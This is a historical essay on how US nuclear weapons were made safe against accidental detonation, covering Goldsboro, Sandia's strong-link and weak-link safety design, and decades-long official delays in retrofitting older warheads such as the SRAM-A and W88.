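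These were the extra switches that the Army opposed for fear of duds. Stevens, who was there, remembers a more specific complaint from the Army's design agency, Picatinny Arsenal. The new switches were to close as the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. Picatinny's own arming equipment had to work at the same moment, and Army Captain Samuel Skemp argued that the switches might interfere with it. He also doubted they would add any safety.

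Sandia's engineers avoided the argument by reversing the switches so that they closed under the acceleration of launch instead. This kept the barrier in place during storage and handling, where the danger was, and removed it long before re-entry. The Air Force group endorsed the switches, and kits for existing warheads were due by August 1959. The Army never accepted that the switches were needed. The reversal removed Skemp's particular objection, but a switch that failed to close at launch would still have produced a dud.

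Sensors were also flawed, especially in bombs. A missile warhead in storage is unlikely to experience anything like a launch, but a bomb that falls from an aircraft by accident passes through the same air as one dropped on purpose, so a sensor may respond to both in the same way.

### Goldsboro, January 1961

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed during an airborne alert flight over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft broke up somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 feet, killing three of its eight crew members, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. One bomb dropped freely and broke apart when it hit the ground. A part containing uranium sank into waterlogged farmland, and a search team dug down 50 feet without recovering it. The other bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb landed with little damage.

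Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer, reviewed the accident in an internal memorandum of October 1969, which Weaver quotes. Jones was most concerned about the bomb with the parachute. The breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, the ready/safe switch, was still set to safe and kept the firing signal from reaching the explosive. Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe.

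Three of the mechanisms failed together, so they amounted to a single barrier against this kind of accident. The bomb's only other barrier was the switch that needed 28 volts to operate.

The Mark 39 was one of Hollingsworth's projects, and Stevens writes that the disagreement over whether to use one switch or two later proved important at Goldsboro. Sandia had already designed a modification, which grew out of the 1957 board's recommendations, that would have made the bomb respond better to such an accident. The kits were on their way to the Air Force when the B-52 crashed. Afterwards the Air Force took all bombs of this type off deployment until technicians had installed the kits.

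Specialists disagree about how close the bomb came to a nuclear explosion. Jones thought it was very close, because he did not trust the switch that had prevented one. Inspectors had found several times that weapons had flown with this switch already closed, because of shorted wires or human error. In statements after accidents, however, the military called a nuclear explosion "essentially impossible". Those who took this view could reply that designers had included the switch for such a case, and that it worked.

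Jones has the better argument. One success is weak evidence of how often the switch would work, and a disintegrating bomber is full of torn wires, some of them carrying the voltage that closes the switch. Sandia's 25 inadvertent operations also support him, although they do not show how likely a closure was during a breakup. The results of the examination of the recovered parts might narrow the disagreement, but Stevens had to leave them out of his unclassified history.

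### One-point safety and the opposite failure

A switch can keep current from the detonators, but it cannot stop a fire or an impact from setting off the explosive directly. Such an explosion would normally start at one point, and a weapon is called one-point safe if an explosion that starts this way produces practically no nuclear yield.

Before 1968, the laboratories could interpret this standard generously. Stevens describes a case in which an explosion starting at one particular point had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a nuclear yield. The chance of an explosion starting there was also estimated at about one in a thousand, so the combined chance was one in a million. The revised definition, introduced with the Walske criteria, applied the one-in-a-million limit to an explosion starting at any point, so a design with such a weak point could no longer pass.

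Designers can make a weapon one-point safe through the shape and materials of the nuclear assembly, or by adding a mechanical safing device that physically prevents a nuclear yield until a motor moves it out of the way. Some of these devices are so effective that the weapon would give no significant yield even if every detonator fired correctly. They provide excellent protection in a crash, but if the device fails to move when a crew launches the weapon, the warhead is a dud.

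In the late 1950s, the laboratory at Livermore preferred mechanical safing, while Sandia preferred to improve the electrical system. The Navy had long insisted on weapons with a removable part that the local commander could hold until he meant to use them. But fitting the part took time, and Stevens writes that the delay became intolerable for missiles on submarines. Those warheads needed a safety device that stayed inside the weapon and disengaged automatically.

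A Livermore physicist designed the first mechanical safing device in a hurry, and Sandia's engineers arranged its production. It ran on a spring-wound motor because Sandia had failed to get the Navy to provide enough electricity for an electric one. The device worked in development tests, which engineers ran in ordinary air. But there was no oxygen inside a finished warhead, which changed the metal surfaces that slid against each other. Friction increased until the spring could no longer move the device. Routine tests of stockpiled weapons revealed the fault, and the Navy needed an expensive refit.

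Stevens does not name the warhead, but his description fits the W47, which Livermore designed for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile and which is well known for a safing device that jammed. He also does not say how many warheads were affected. Encyclopedias often give a figure of 50 to 75 percent duds, but without a laboratory or official source it is best treated as unconfirmed. Stevens does establish that the fault was in the design and the sealed environment, so it could affect many warheads at once.

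One successful test does not rule out even the highest estimate of the W47's failure rate. In the Frigate Bird test of May 1962, a submarine launched a Polaris missile with a live W47 warhead, which exploded over the Pacific as planned. Such a test would still have succeeded half the time if half of all W47s had been duds, and a quarter of the time if three-quarters had been.

Other weapons besides the W47 had hidden faults. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) state in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems. In each case, the laboratories had thought the weapon reliable when it entered service. The three worked at Livermore and were arguing against limits on testing, so they had a reason to stress such problems. They also describe the official order of priorities for a new warhead, in which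 nuclear safety came first and operational reliability fourth. When two requirements conflicted, designers had to meet the higher one while compromising the lower as little as possible.

The danger at Goldsboro was that a safety device would operate when nobody wanted it to, whereas the device in the Navy's warhead failed to operate when it should. The laboratories' 1961 design rules required that a faulty part leave the weapon safe rather than armed, so by that standard the Navy's was the preferable kind of failure. But the submarine force existed to guarantee retaliation, so a large number of duds would also have been a disaster, and its crews had no way of noticing them.

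After hydrogen bombs fell on Palomares, Spain, an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed adding mechanical safing to all nuclear bombs and many warheads. In 1967 Jack Howard, a senior Sandia manager who had recently returned from the Pentagon, agreed that more study was needed but warned Teller that designers had already added so many safety parts in series that more might become "counterproductive".

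He suggested adding protection only where the hazard existed. A warhead for a silo-based missile might need an extra barrier during transport by truck or aircraft, but not once it was in place. Engineers could then build the barrier into the shipping container, so it would not add weight to the missile or raise the risk of a dud.

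## How modern warheads are kept from firing by accident

In 1968, the year after Howard warned that adding more and more safety parts might become counterproductive, Sandia set up a small department to look for a better approach. Its manager, Stevens, told his staff they would either make weapons safer by orders of magnitude or go back to ordinary development work.

Stevens distrusted the calculations then in use. Contractors drew fault trees, which are diagrams of how small failures could combine into a disaster, and often put the chance of disaster below one in a billion, though no data existed to support such numbers. To test whether a complete analysis was possible, the department tried one on an invented circuit. Its switches resembled those of early weapons, but the engineers described it as an electric stove so that an outside contractor could work on it without secrecy rules. Trial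 runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer showed that the circuit could fail in far too many ways to check them all.

### What fire does to a circuit

A fire makes the problem worse because it changes the circuit. Designers had assumed that these changes would tend to leave a weapon safe, because soldered joints would melt and break the circuit, and a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Donnell writes that these assumptions had no technical basis, and that some short circuits could spread the damage and make the weapon more dangerous. Plummer and Greenwood write that designers were in effect relying on charred insulation and melted solder when they should have engineered a safety device.

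Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia's engineers heated warhead materials, starting with bare parts, such as the plastic coating on copper wire, and moving on to circuit boards sealed in plastic. They had hoped to write a handbook telling designers how each material behaved in an accident. Instead they found that every sealing plastic they tested would char within some range of temperature and time, and that current could then pass between circuits the plastic was meant to insulate. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, according to Weaver, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. The department filled a "burned board room" with the charred parts and showed it to Sandia's managers and visiting defense officials.

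One of the damaged boards came from a weapon that had just entered production. When engineers ran a heavy current through its ground circuit, the plastic charred and metal spattered across the board, which created new paths for electricity. Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall the few weapons already delivered. It then added fuses to the design.

Real accidents are also more varied than laboratory tests. Donnell warns that one accident can combine fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity, and that designers should assume these come in the worst possible order. Nobody could test every combination, so Stevens's department stopped asking how a whole weapon would behave in a fire and instead asked whether engineers could choose a few parts and make sure they behaved as predicted.

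### Isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence

The department had the basic idea by mid-1969. It grew into Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS, and the first weapons with it entered the stockpile in 1977. Sandia's engineers describe ENDS using three principles and a fourth, independence, that supports them.

Isolation means enclosing the parts that can set off the weapon, such as the detonators and the firing circuit, in a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. No short circuit outside the barrier can then send current to the detonators. Plummer and Greenwood point out that a weapon with a perfect barrier would be perfectly safe but useless, because some energy has to get in to fire it. The barrier therefore needs an entrance, and a rugged mechanical switch called a strong link keeps it shut until someone means to use the weapon.

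Incompatibility means that the entrance opens only in response to something an accident will not produce. The old ready/safe switch lacked this protection, because any loose wire carrying 28 volts could close it. A strong link responds only to a unique signal, a complex pattern of pulses. Engineers analyze each pattern to check that the chance of natural events or damaged wiring producing it is far below one in a million. Weaver adds that the weapon does not contain the pattern until the crew deliberately arms it. A wrong pattern locks the strong link permanently in the safe position.

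The signal is, as Donnell writes, an unambiguous sign of human intent, so unlike a sensor, it can also distinguish a bomb that the crew dropped from one that fell out of a damaged aircraft. It guards against accidents rather than unauthorized use, which coded locks are meant to prevent.

Inoperability covers accidents so severe that no barrier would survive. Engineers build one necessary part, the weak link, to fail permanently before the barrier or the strong links do. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must break long before the steel around it softens. A weak link needs no sensor or power supply to work. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, calls such features passive and contrasts them with a car's air bag, which must be triggered to work.

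Safety subsystems are meant to be independent, so that whatever makes one fail does not make another fail too. Independence lets engineers multiply the chances of failure. If two subsystems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, engineers can claim a one-in-a-million chance that both fail.

### A fire, from start to finish

Suppose a truck carrying a warhead hits a power line and its fuel catches fire, a case adapted from Wolfgang. Engineers assume that the crash has already disabled the ordinary safety switch, so current from the power line reaches the strong links. The strong links stay locked because the current does not carry the right pattern. At this point the weak link is intact and the warhead could still work, so only the strong links and the barrier protect it from the current.

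As the fire heats the warhead, insulation outside the barrier chars and current flows along unplanned paths, but the strong links still block it. When the temperature rises high enough, the weak link fails. The warhead is then permanently a dud, even if a crew sends it every correct signal.

If the fire keeps burning after the weak link fails, the strong links and the barrier eventually weaken too. Current may then reach the firing parts, but it cannot fire the weapon without a working weak link. If firefighters put the fire out before the weak link fails, the strong links should still be sound, since they withstand more heat.

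Wolfgang calls this a "thermal race" and asks whether an ice cream bar or a steel lock would melt first. The danger is that the strong links fail while the weak link still works. Engineers therefore need to know that the weak link fails at a lower temperature, which they can measure, and that it gets as hot as the strong links do. They do not have to predict how hot a fire will get or how long it will last. Fires heat objects unevenly, so the links should ideally sit side by side. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the earliest designs did not always place them this way.

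A weak link built to fail in heat gives no protection in an accident without a fire. If the truck had only hit the power line, the weak link would have survived and safety would have depended on the strong links. Weaver says the designers of ENDS also encourage the use of weak links that fail when something crushes or strikes the weapon.

Strong links cannot stop a fire from setting off the high explosive directly, so the weapon must also be one-point safe.

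### An authorized use

When the president orders the use of the same warhead, it can arm only if the ordinary safety switch closes, the crew's signal reaches one strong link in exactly the right pattern, the motion of a proper flight operates the other strong link, and the weak link is intact. The fuze and firing system must then work too.

If the safety switch, the two strong links and the weak link each worked 999 times in 1,000 (an illustrative figure), all four would work together about 996 times in 1,000. Locking permanently after a wrong signal prevents a burning circuit from sending one pattern after another until one works, but it also means that a fault that garbles a genuine signal could turn the weapon into a dud.

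The weak link reduces reliability less than this sum suggests, because it is a part the weapon needs in order to fire anyway. Drell and colleagues give the example of a capacitor, which stores electrical energy. Designers make it from materials that fail in a fire but not in ordinary service. Walske's criteria allow an accident to ruin a weapon, and one fewer usable weapon matters little in peacetime.

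Strong links add intricate parts to a warhead. Sandia Lab News (2013) reported that workers assembled some of the tiny pieces by hand, at times with a microscope and tweezers. A factory in Kansas City had just built its thousandth strong link for the W76-1, a refurbished warhead for submarine missiles. The newspaper, which Sandia publishes, described the aim as improving safety without compromising reliability.

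Plummer and Greenwood write that engineers designed a second generation of strong links partly to raise reliability and lower manufacturing cost by using fewer parts. Brewer recommends keeping the causes of a dud separate from the causes of an accident. For example, if the mechanism that opens a strong link breaks, the shutter that blocks stray current should still hold. Designers can then improve the mechanism without weakening the shutter, and Brewer argues that this can make the whole device simpler.

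### Weight and money

From 1968 to 1970, Sandia and Los Alamos also worked on Project Crescent, a design for a bomb that would survive a crash or fire without its high explosive going off. A very strong, insulated case would hold the explosive and other critical parts. According to Stevens, tests on scale models showed that this would make the bomb several inches wider and proportionally heavier, which the Air Force would probably have disliked. The project also produced a safety switch that responded only to a train of pulses, an early demonstration of what a new electrical design could do.

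Protecting a small group of electrical parts takes much less material than armoring a bomb, but it still takes space. Plummer and Greenwood noted in 1998 that some older weapons had no room for strong links in their firing systems, so engineers were trying to shrink other components.

Insensitive high explosive is very hard to set off by accident. Drell and colleagues report that it detonates on impact at 1,200 to 1,300 miles an hour, compared with about 100 for conventional high explosive. But it contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. Designers accept the extra weight mainly to avoid scattering plutonium in an accident, which strong links and weak links do not prevent.

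Drell and colleagues called ENDS "relatively simple and inexpensive" and urged the government to put it in every weapon. That description fits new designs, because engineers can plan for the parts from the start. Adding them to finished weapons costs much more, which was one reason installation took decades.

Later improvements have been harder to justify. The B61-12, a refurbished bomb, has new strong links and weak links, but Weaver writes that the program shelved more substantial safety proposals because of their cost and development time. He also cites a 2012 workshop where most participants were more worried about cost, security, and command and control than about the safety of existing warheads.

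The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* argued that safety upgrades bring several orders of magnitude less benefit per dollar than other federal spending on safety. The group campaigns against the weapons laboratories' programs, but the comparison is fair, because money spent on a slightly better strong link could have gone to road safety. The result depends heavily on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which nobody can measure, and on how many people one would kill.

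### How independent are the safeguards?

The one-in-a-million claim holds only if no single cause is likely to defeat both strong links. A long fire would defeat both, but the design copes with this because the same heat makes the weak link fail first. The strong links therefore don't need to be independent of each other in that case, but they do when electricity or an impact threatens them and leaves the weak link working.

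It is hard to establish that a warhead's parts would fail independently in an accident. *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) gives the example of lightning, which might melt one part, burn another, short-circuit a third and drive a fourth into an unsafe position. The failures look unrelated but have one cause. With so few accidents to study, designers have to use judgment, and Brewer warns them against relying on independence without a rigorous technical case.

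To build that case, engineers make the subsystems different in how they work, when they operate and where they sit. They may use different materials and kinds of energy, put a physical wall between the parts, or give the work to separate design teams. Brewer also suggests imagining a change to the signal that opens one safety feature and asking whether the other would need changing too. If so, the two may share a weakness.

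These measures become more difficult to apply as a design grows. Weaver writes that true independence is harder to achieve as engineers add complexity, which limits how far they can improve safety by adding subsystems. Plummer and Greenwood say that designers would like each strong link to have its own kind of weak link but sometimes lack the space or suitable parts.

Tests cannot confirm that a weapon meets Walske's limits. Brewer says Sandia's engineers therefore assert, rather than prove, that it does, based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. The physics is a real advance on the fault trees that Stevens distrusted, because a melting point is much easier to check than a list of every possible short circuit. But the one-in-a-million figure for a whole weapon still involves a good deal of opinion.

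Sandia has a separate department to challenge that opinion. It grew out of the safety group of 1968, and has its own funding and managers so that its staff do not answer to the designers whose work they examine. Plummer and Greenwood write that its reviewers list the places where a design departs from the safety principles, but do not grade the weapon as good or acceptable. The reviewers then report to military and Energy Department officials before the weapon enters the stockpile.

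## Why safer warheads took decades to deploy

Sandia's reviewers could challenge a new design before it entered the stockpile, but by the early 1970s the armed services already held thousands of weapons that predated ENDS. Sandia had developed the system by 1972, and the first weapons with it entered service in 1977. In 1990, Drell and colleagues reported that 52 percent of the stockpile had it. The remaining weapons did not meet the limits that Walske had set in 1968. Insensitive high explosive, which entered service in 1979, spread more slowly and was in a quarter of the stockpile by 1990.

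Some delay was unavoidable because the factories could build or rebuild only a limited number of weapons a year. But a presidential task group under Judge William Clark concluded in 1985 that the government had known since 1973 how to make the stockpile safer. The group found it "distressing" that nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984.

### The Fowler letter

Bob Peurifoy, who had insisted on acceleration switches in the W49 warhead, became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile in light of the new research on fires and crashes. He decided that the weapons carried by aircraft posed a serious risk and proposed fitting strong links and weak links to four older types of bomb. His superior, Vice President Glenn Fowler, agreed.

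Their own colleagues were the first to turn the proposal down. Stevens writes that when Sandia's top managers heard it in February 1974, their reactions ranged from indifference to direct opposition. Two other vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, successfully opposed a retrofit, arguing that it would imply that Sandia had made mistakes. They also thought that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the work would take resources from more challenging research.

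In April, Fowler and Peurifoy took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons office. He listened but offered no support, so they decided to put their concerns on the record. In a letter to Graves dated November 15, 1974, Fowler asked the government to retire or retrofit seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next decade and to replace four others with new designs.

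Fowler also asked that the Secretary of Defense be told about the risks of Quick Reaction Alert, in which aircraft were kept loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off at short notice. In the meantime, he recommended limiting it to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". The limit would have cost far less than rebuilding bombs, but it would have reduced readiness immediately.

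The letter shocked Don Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons. Cotter had once worked at Sandia, where he argued for a second safety switch in bombs. He and Graves visited the laboratory and saw the charred circuit boards. According to Stevens, both men reacted angrily. Burr, citing interviews by Schlosser, quotes Cotter as answering, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

The dispute was mainly about what to do with old weapons. Cotter's office was more willing to improve new ones, and his executive secretary, Colonel Dick Brodie, soon arranged for insensitive explosive to be mandatory in the B77, the only new weapon then in development.

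By mid-1985, Sandia staff had given what became known as the burned-board briefing about 245 times. By 1990, about 5,000 people had heard it, including senior officers and civilian heads of the armed services.

### Waiting for replacements

Stevens describes the official response to Fowler as mostly "delaying actions" in the form of demands for detailed safety studies. The largest study began in 1975 and covered the whole stockpile. Stevens nonetheless admired its technical quality. It produced a single definition of modern safety standards and a way to rank accidents by severity and likelihood. The government needed both to decide which weapons to fix first.

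Brodie then retired from the Air Force, joined Sandia and used the study to draw up a schedule of retirements, retrofits and replacements that the factories could carry out. The Pentagon replied in March 1979, more than four years after Fowler's letter. It endorsed the goal in principle but preferred replacement, and it would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with the production of new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. Engineers eventually retrofitted three types, while early retirements and changes in deployment achieved the aims for six.

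Replacing an old weapon could make more sense than retrofitting it, because safety features cost less in a new design and a retrofit used factory time on a weapon that might soon be retired. But the old weapon stayed dangerous until its replacement arrived, and replacements were often late or never arrived. For example, the government canceled the B77 bomb in December 1977 because it cost too much. Livermore blamed enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) for the expense, although later reviews attributed it to the many new technologies throughout the design.

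Even a new bomb could lose some of its protection on alert. The B61-5, which entered production in late 1977, was the first weapon with most of the latest safety features. The aging F-4 fighter-bomber, one of the aircraft that would carry it, lacked the equipment to send one of the required arming signals after takeoff. The Air Force therefore had Sandia add an external switch that bypassed one of the bomb's two safety components. Under the proposed rules, crews would set the switch to bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it there throughout the alert period.

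Sandia objected that the component guarded against the kind of electrical fault that F-4s had been having. At least five such incidents had occurred in the previous four years, and one had operated a safety component in a bomb. After visiting a base in West Germany, a review group recommended approving the rules anyway. Leon Smith, a Sandia director, dissented, arguing that crews could wait until the last opportunity before takeoff to use the bypass and still meet the required launch time. If he was right, the Air Force was giving up safety for no gain in readiness. Sandia's managers dropped the matter, partly because the F-4 would soon lose its nuclear role.

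### The missile on the runway

The Short-Range Attack Missile, or SRAM-A, became the main test of whether the government would act on such warnings. Its W69 warhead lacked ENDS, and Strategic Air Command kept bombers on runway alert with the missiles aboard. Drell and colleagues describe the dangers of a fire during engine-start drills and of another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber. Either could scatter plutonium or possibly cause a nuclear explosion. Officials had heard such warnings since 1974.

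In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, tried to bring the Nuclear Weapons Council, a senior body of the Defense and Energy departments, to Sandia for a briefing on older weapons. He wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programs, and got no reply. In March, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the department's undersecretary, who agreed that it was serious and assigned it to Wade. Wade and Robert Barker, his counterpart at the Pentagon, then exchanged letters that Stevens calls evasive.

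Shortly before he left in 1989, Welber signed another letter. His staff had addressed the draft to the undersecretary, but Welber softened the wording and sent it to Wade, hoping to keep good relations with the office that oversaw Sandia. Wade did not answer this one either.

Gordon Moe, a defense consultant, led a review of weapon safety for the Energy Department. In July 1988, his panel warned that the potential for an accident would "remain unacceptably high" until the government resolved the issues that critics had raised.

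The warning finally reached the cabinet as a result of a campaign trip. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico to support a colleague's re-election, and the two visited Sandia, where Peurifoy briefed them. Glenn asked whether James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, had heard the briefing, and said he would raise the matter with Watkins. Moe then briefed Watkins and the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, and insisted that Peurifoy attend.

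The two departments began a formal study of the missile. An Energy Department reviewer had already judged that the missile did not meet the safety standards, but Barker's terms required the new study to estimate specific probabilities. The bombers stayed on alert with the missiles during the study.

On May 23, 1990, The Washington Post published the story, and the directors of the three weapons laboratories testified to the Senate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*, all three wanted fewer of the missiles on alert bombers. One of them, Narath, by then Sandia's president, had helped defeat Peurifoy's retrofit in 1974. A senior Energy Department official told the senators that the weapons were safe but that the SRAM-A would "probably" come off alert. On June 8, Cheney ordered its removal. In July the joint study confirmed that the missile's safety was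 inadequate, and in December Cheney made the peacetime ban on loading it permanent.

The National Security Archive (2022) credits Congress and leaks to the press with forcing the agencies to confront the problem. The timing supports this, since internal warnings had gone on for 16 years and Cheney acted 16 days after the story appeared. But he had already heard the briefing, the study was nearly finished and the Cold War was ending, so the missile might have come off alert that year anyway. Publicity probably sped up the decision, though Moe and Peurifoy had done much to prepare it.

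The SRAM-A also shows the weakness of waiting for a replacement. According to a timeline in Stevens's history, the government started and then ended several projects to replace or upgrade the missile. President George H. W. Bush canceled the last planned replacement, SRAM II, in 1991. Yet Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, thought that engineers could have retrofitted the old warhead without any nuclear tests.

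### The Trident II warhead

The SRAM-A dispute was over an old weapon, but in 1983 the Navy chose the less safe explosive for a new one, the W88 warhead for its Trident II submarine missile. Insensitive explosive had entered service four years earlier.

The missile had to fit the launch tube of an existing submarine, reach targets at least 4,100 nautical miles away and carry warheads powerful enough to destroy Soviet silos and underground command posts. Designers saved space by letting the third-stage motor project up through the section that carries the warheads, according to the Stanford University News Service. The eight warheads therefore sit in a ring around a motor whose propellant can detonate.

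If the motor exploded while a crane was loading the missile, fragments could hit the warheads from the side. Drell and colleagues worried that several impacts at once, which one-point safety does not cover, might set off the conventional explosive and scatter plutonium, or possibly cause a nuclear yield.

Insensitive explosive would have made the warheads harder to set off, and a different propellant would have made the motor very hard or impossible to detonate. The propellant the Navy chose can detonate from an explosive charge of about a thousandth of an ounce, whereas the safer kind needs more than 350 ounces. But the safer propellant gives slightly less thrust for its weight. Drell and colleagues estimated what each change would have cost:

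| Safer choice | Cost in military capability |
|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive, with range and number of warheads unchanged | A modest cut in the yield of each warhead |
| Insensitive explosive, with yield and number of warheads unchanged | About 10 percent of maximum range |
| Insensitive explosive, with range and yield unchanged | One warhead in eight |
| Safer propellant in the third stage | 100 to 150 nautical miles, or less than 4 percent of maximum range |

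The first three rows are alternatives, so the Navy would have had to accept only one of them, but it considered even one too much. A shorter range would have put some targets out of reach or confined the submarines to a smaller part of the ocean, where an enemy could find them more easily. The Navy also expected almost no safety benefit from insensitive explosive, because it handled the missiles at isolated bases and then took them to sea. According to Burr, the Navy overruled safety experts who wanted the change, then reviewed its handling procedures to make up for any added risk.

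Part of the danger came from the Navy's practice of loading missiles with the warheads already attached. Drell and colleagues pointed out that an accident during loading would not threaten the warheads if crews attached them afterwards. This change would not have reduced the missiles' range.

On the day of the Senate hearing, Cheney defended the W88 as "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed" and said it met all current standards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Drell and colleagues were less sure. They wrote that the government still lacked the data for a credible analysis, and recommended an urgent review of whether to redesign the missile. There was time to reconsider because the shutdown of the Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium parts, had stopped production.

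Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, sided mostly with Cheney. He wrote that the safety tests done so far suggested that insensitive explosive would improve the W88 but was not necessary to meet the requirements. He added that the high explosive in American warheads had detonated in only two accidents, at Palomares in 1966 and at Thule, Greenland, in 1968, and that both involved bombers. He knew of no accident with a submarine missile that had released plutonium. But he thought the Navy, being exempt from using insensitive explosive, had to take stricter handling precautions. If the government wanted a safer warhead, he wrote, it could adapt one already in development with no more than one or two extra nuclear tests.

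According to von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, safety became the laboratories' leading argument against a nuclear test ban in 1990. Members of Congress who favored a ban had asked Kidder how many tests safety required, while the Drell panel had to advise on safety itself. Von Hippel still found that the Kidder and Drell assessments largely agreed on the problems in the existing stockpile and the near-term remedies. They differed mainly over whether to develop radically new designs, such as a warhead that keeps its plutonium apart from the explosive until it is armed.

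Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, studied the operational effects and cost of changing Trident in more detail and concluded that the operational effects would be minor, especially if arms control reduced the number of warheads on each missile. According to the Stanford University News Service, the safer propellant would shrink the submarines' patrol area by 8 to 13 percent, but removing one warhead would restore all the lost range. Redesigned warheads would be 10 to 20 percent less able to destroy hardened targets. The options would cost $1.8 billion to $5 billion and take two to five years.

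Those sums are hard to justify by the cost of cleaning up after an accident. If an accident cost $5 billion, even the cheapest option would pay for itself only if the chance of an accident over the missile's lifetime were above 36 percent. Harvey and Michalowski estimated that a release of ten kilograms of plutonium near a Trident base would cause between 20 and 3,000 additional cancer deaths over 30 years. Counting those deaths strengthens the case for the spending, but the result still depends on the chance of an accident. *Nuclear Weapons Safety and Trident*, a Stanford study, states that nobody can reliably calculate that chance.

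Harvey and Michalowski's better argument was about readiness. The Navy had counted the range it would lose by making the Trident missile safer, but Harvey and Michalowski thought that public anger after a serious accident could end the whole program. They considered Trident the only American force on daily alert that could survive a surprise attack. Accepting a small loss of range for a safer missile might therefore protect the always requirement as well as the never requirement.

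The Navy kept the W88 as it was. Harvey and Michalowski expected an arms treaty to halve the number of warheads on each missile. The treaty never took effect, but the Navy later reduced the load anyway. The smaller load weakened the original reason for using the more powerful explosive. But the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which made any change to the explosive around the plutonium harder to verify.

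At a workshop described by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), some experts thought that past tests and better science would let engineers add safety features with confidence, while others feared that aggressive changes would make the warheads' reliability less certain. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute to Robert L. Peurifoy*, even Peurifoy came to oppose refurbishments that moved weapons further from the tested designs. In the 1980s, a safer W88 would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads. After testing ended, it would also have somewhat reduced confidence that the weapon would work.

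The government began producing a refurbished W88 in 2021. It has a new arming and firing system and better protection against lightning, but its main explosive, though newly supplied, is still conventional. The older Trident warhead, the W76, also kept its conventional explosive when the government refurbished it. *UGM 133 Trident II*, an encyclopedia article, dates that program to between 2008 and 2018. A proposed new warhead, the W93, is not due until the mid-2030s. In 2026, 43 years after the Navy's decision, American submarines still carry warheads without insensitive explosive.

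### Why warnings had so little effect

The Energy Department and its predecessors paid for the warheads, so the delays were not simply a matter of the armed services refusing to pay. But the services stood to lose factory capacity that they wanted for new weapons, and Drell and colleagues found that new production had taken priority over the program to improve old ones. The services also stood to lose missile range or weapons available to alert bombers. An accident would have harmed the services too, but much of the harm would have fallen on people living nearby.

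Commanders may also have given readiness more weight than safety because they could check every day whether bombers were ready to leave, whereas serious accidents were rare. After flights on airborne alert ended in 1968, no American weapon had an accident that scattered plutonium. This explanation is a plausible inference, but the arguments that Stevens records are mostly about cost, replacement and reputation.

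Reputation mattered at Sandia as well as in the Pentagon. Narath and Cook did not want to suggest that the laboratory had been imperfect, and Cotter had helped design some of the weapons he was defending. Some of the strongest resistance came from people who knew the technology well, so the dispute was not simply between cautious engineers and reckless officers.

The review system made it easy for such people to avoid a decision. Drell and colleagues noted that the service using a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and that most of the group's members usually reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired a newer safety committee that included two-star officers, an arrangement the panel called a "career threatening" conflict of interest. The Energy Department's top weapons post had been vacant or filled by an acting official for more than three years. Barker's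 office had to go through three layers of management to reach the Secretary of Defense. Moe eventually left his consulting firm, and Stevens suggests that Moe's campaign against the SRAM-A had displeased people in the military, an important client of the firm.

Secrecy only partly explains the delay, because thousands of people with security clearances had heard the briefing. But secrecy kept the warnings from the public and most of Congress, who might have pressed the Pentagon to act. Officials sometimes did act without outside pressure. According to the National Security Archive, a review found that a crew member could launch a Polaris missile by tampering with its circuits. The Navy proposed a remedy, but an Atomic Energy Commission official judged it inadequate and Walske agreed, so the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars. Fowler and Peurifoy did not get that kind of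 support from Walske's successor, Cotter.

Critics were also easier to dismiss because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Kidder called the nuclear safety record "perfect", which was true but weak evidence that the weapons met Walske's limits. Drell and colleagues wanted to require officials to show that a weapon was safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

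In 1988, investigators discovered that one type of nuclear artillery shell might burst open if struck hard in a sensitive spot. Von Hippel infers from the two 1990 assessments that new computer models had shown that some shells were not one-point safe. The government modified them quickly, and Drell and colleagues praised the response. The engineers who criticized the SRAM-A, by contrast, could not say exactly what its circuits would do in a fire. Officials seem to have acted faster on the fault that engineers could locate than on the danger they could not measure, though two cases do not establish a pattern.

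### Was the delay reasonable?

Defenders of the delay could argue that the risk was low. The director of Livermore told reporters in 1990 that the odds of an accident with the SRAM-A were much less than one in 100, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Palomares and Thule accidents had also happened during airborne alert flights, which had since ended. With limited money, it might have made sense to replace weapons on a normal schedule instead of rebuilding them twice.

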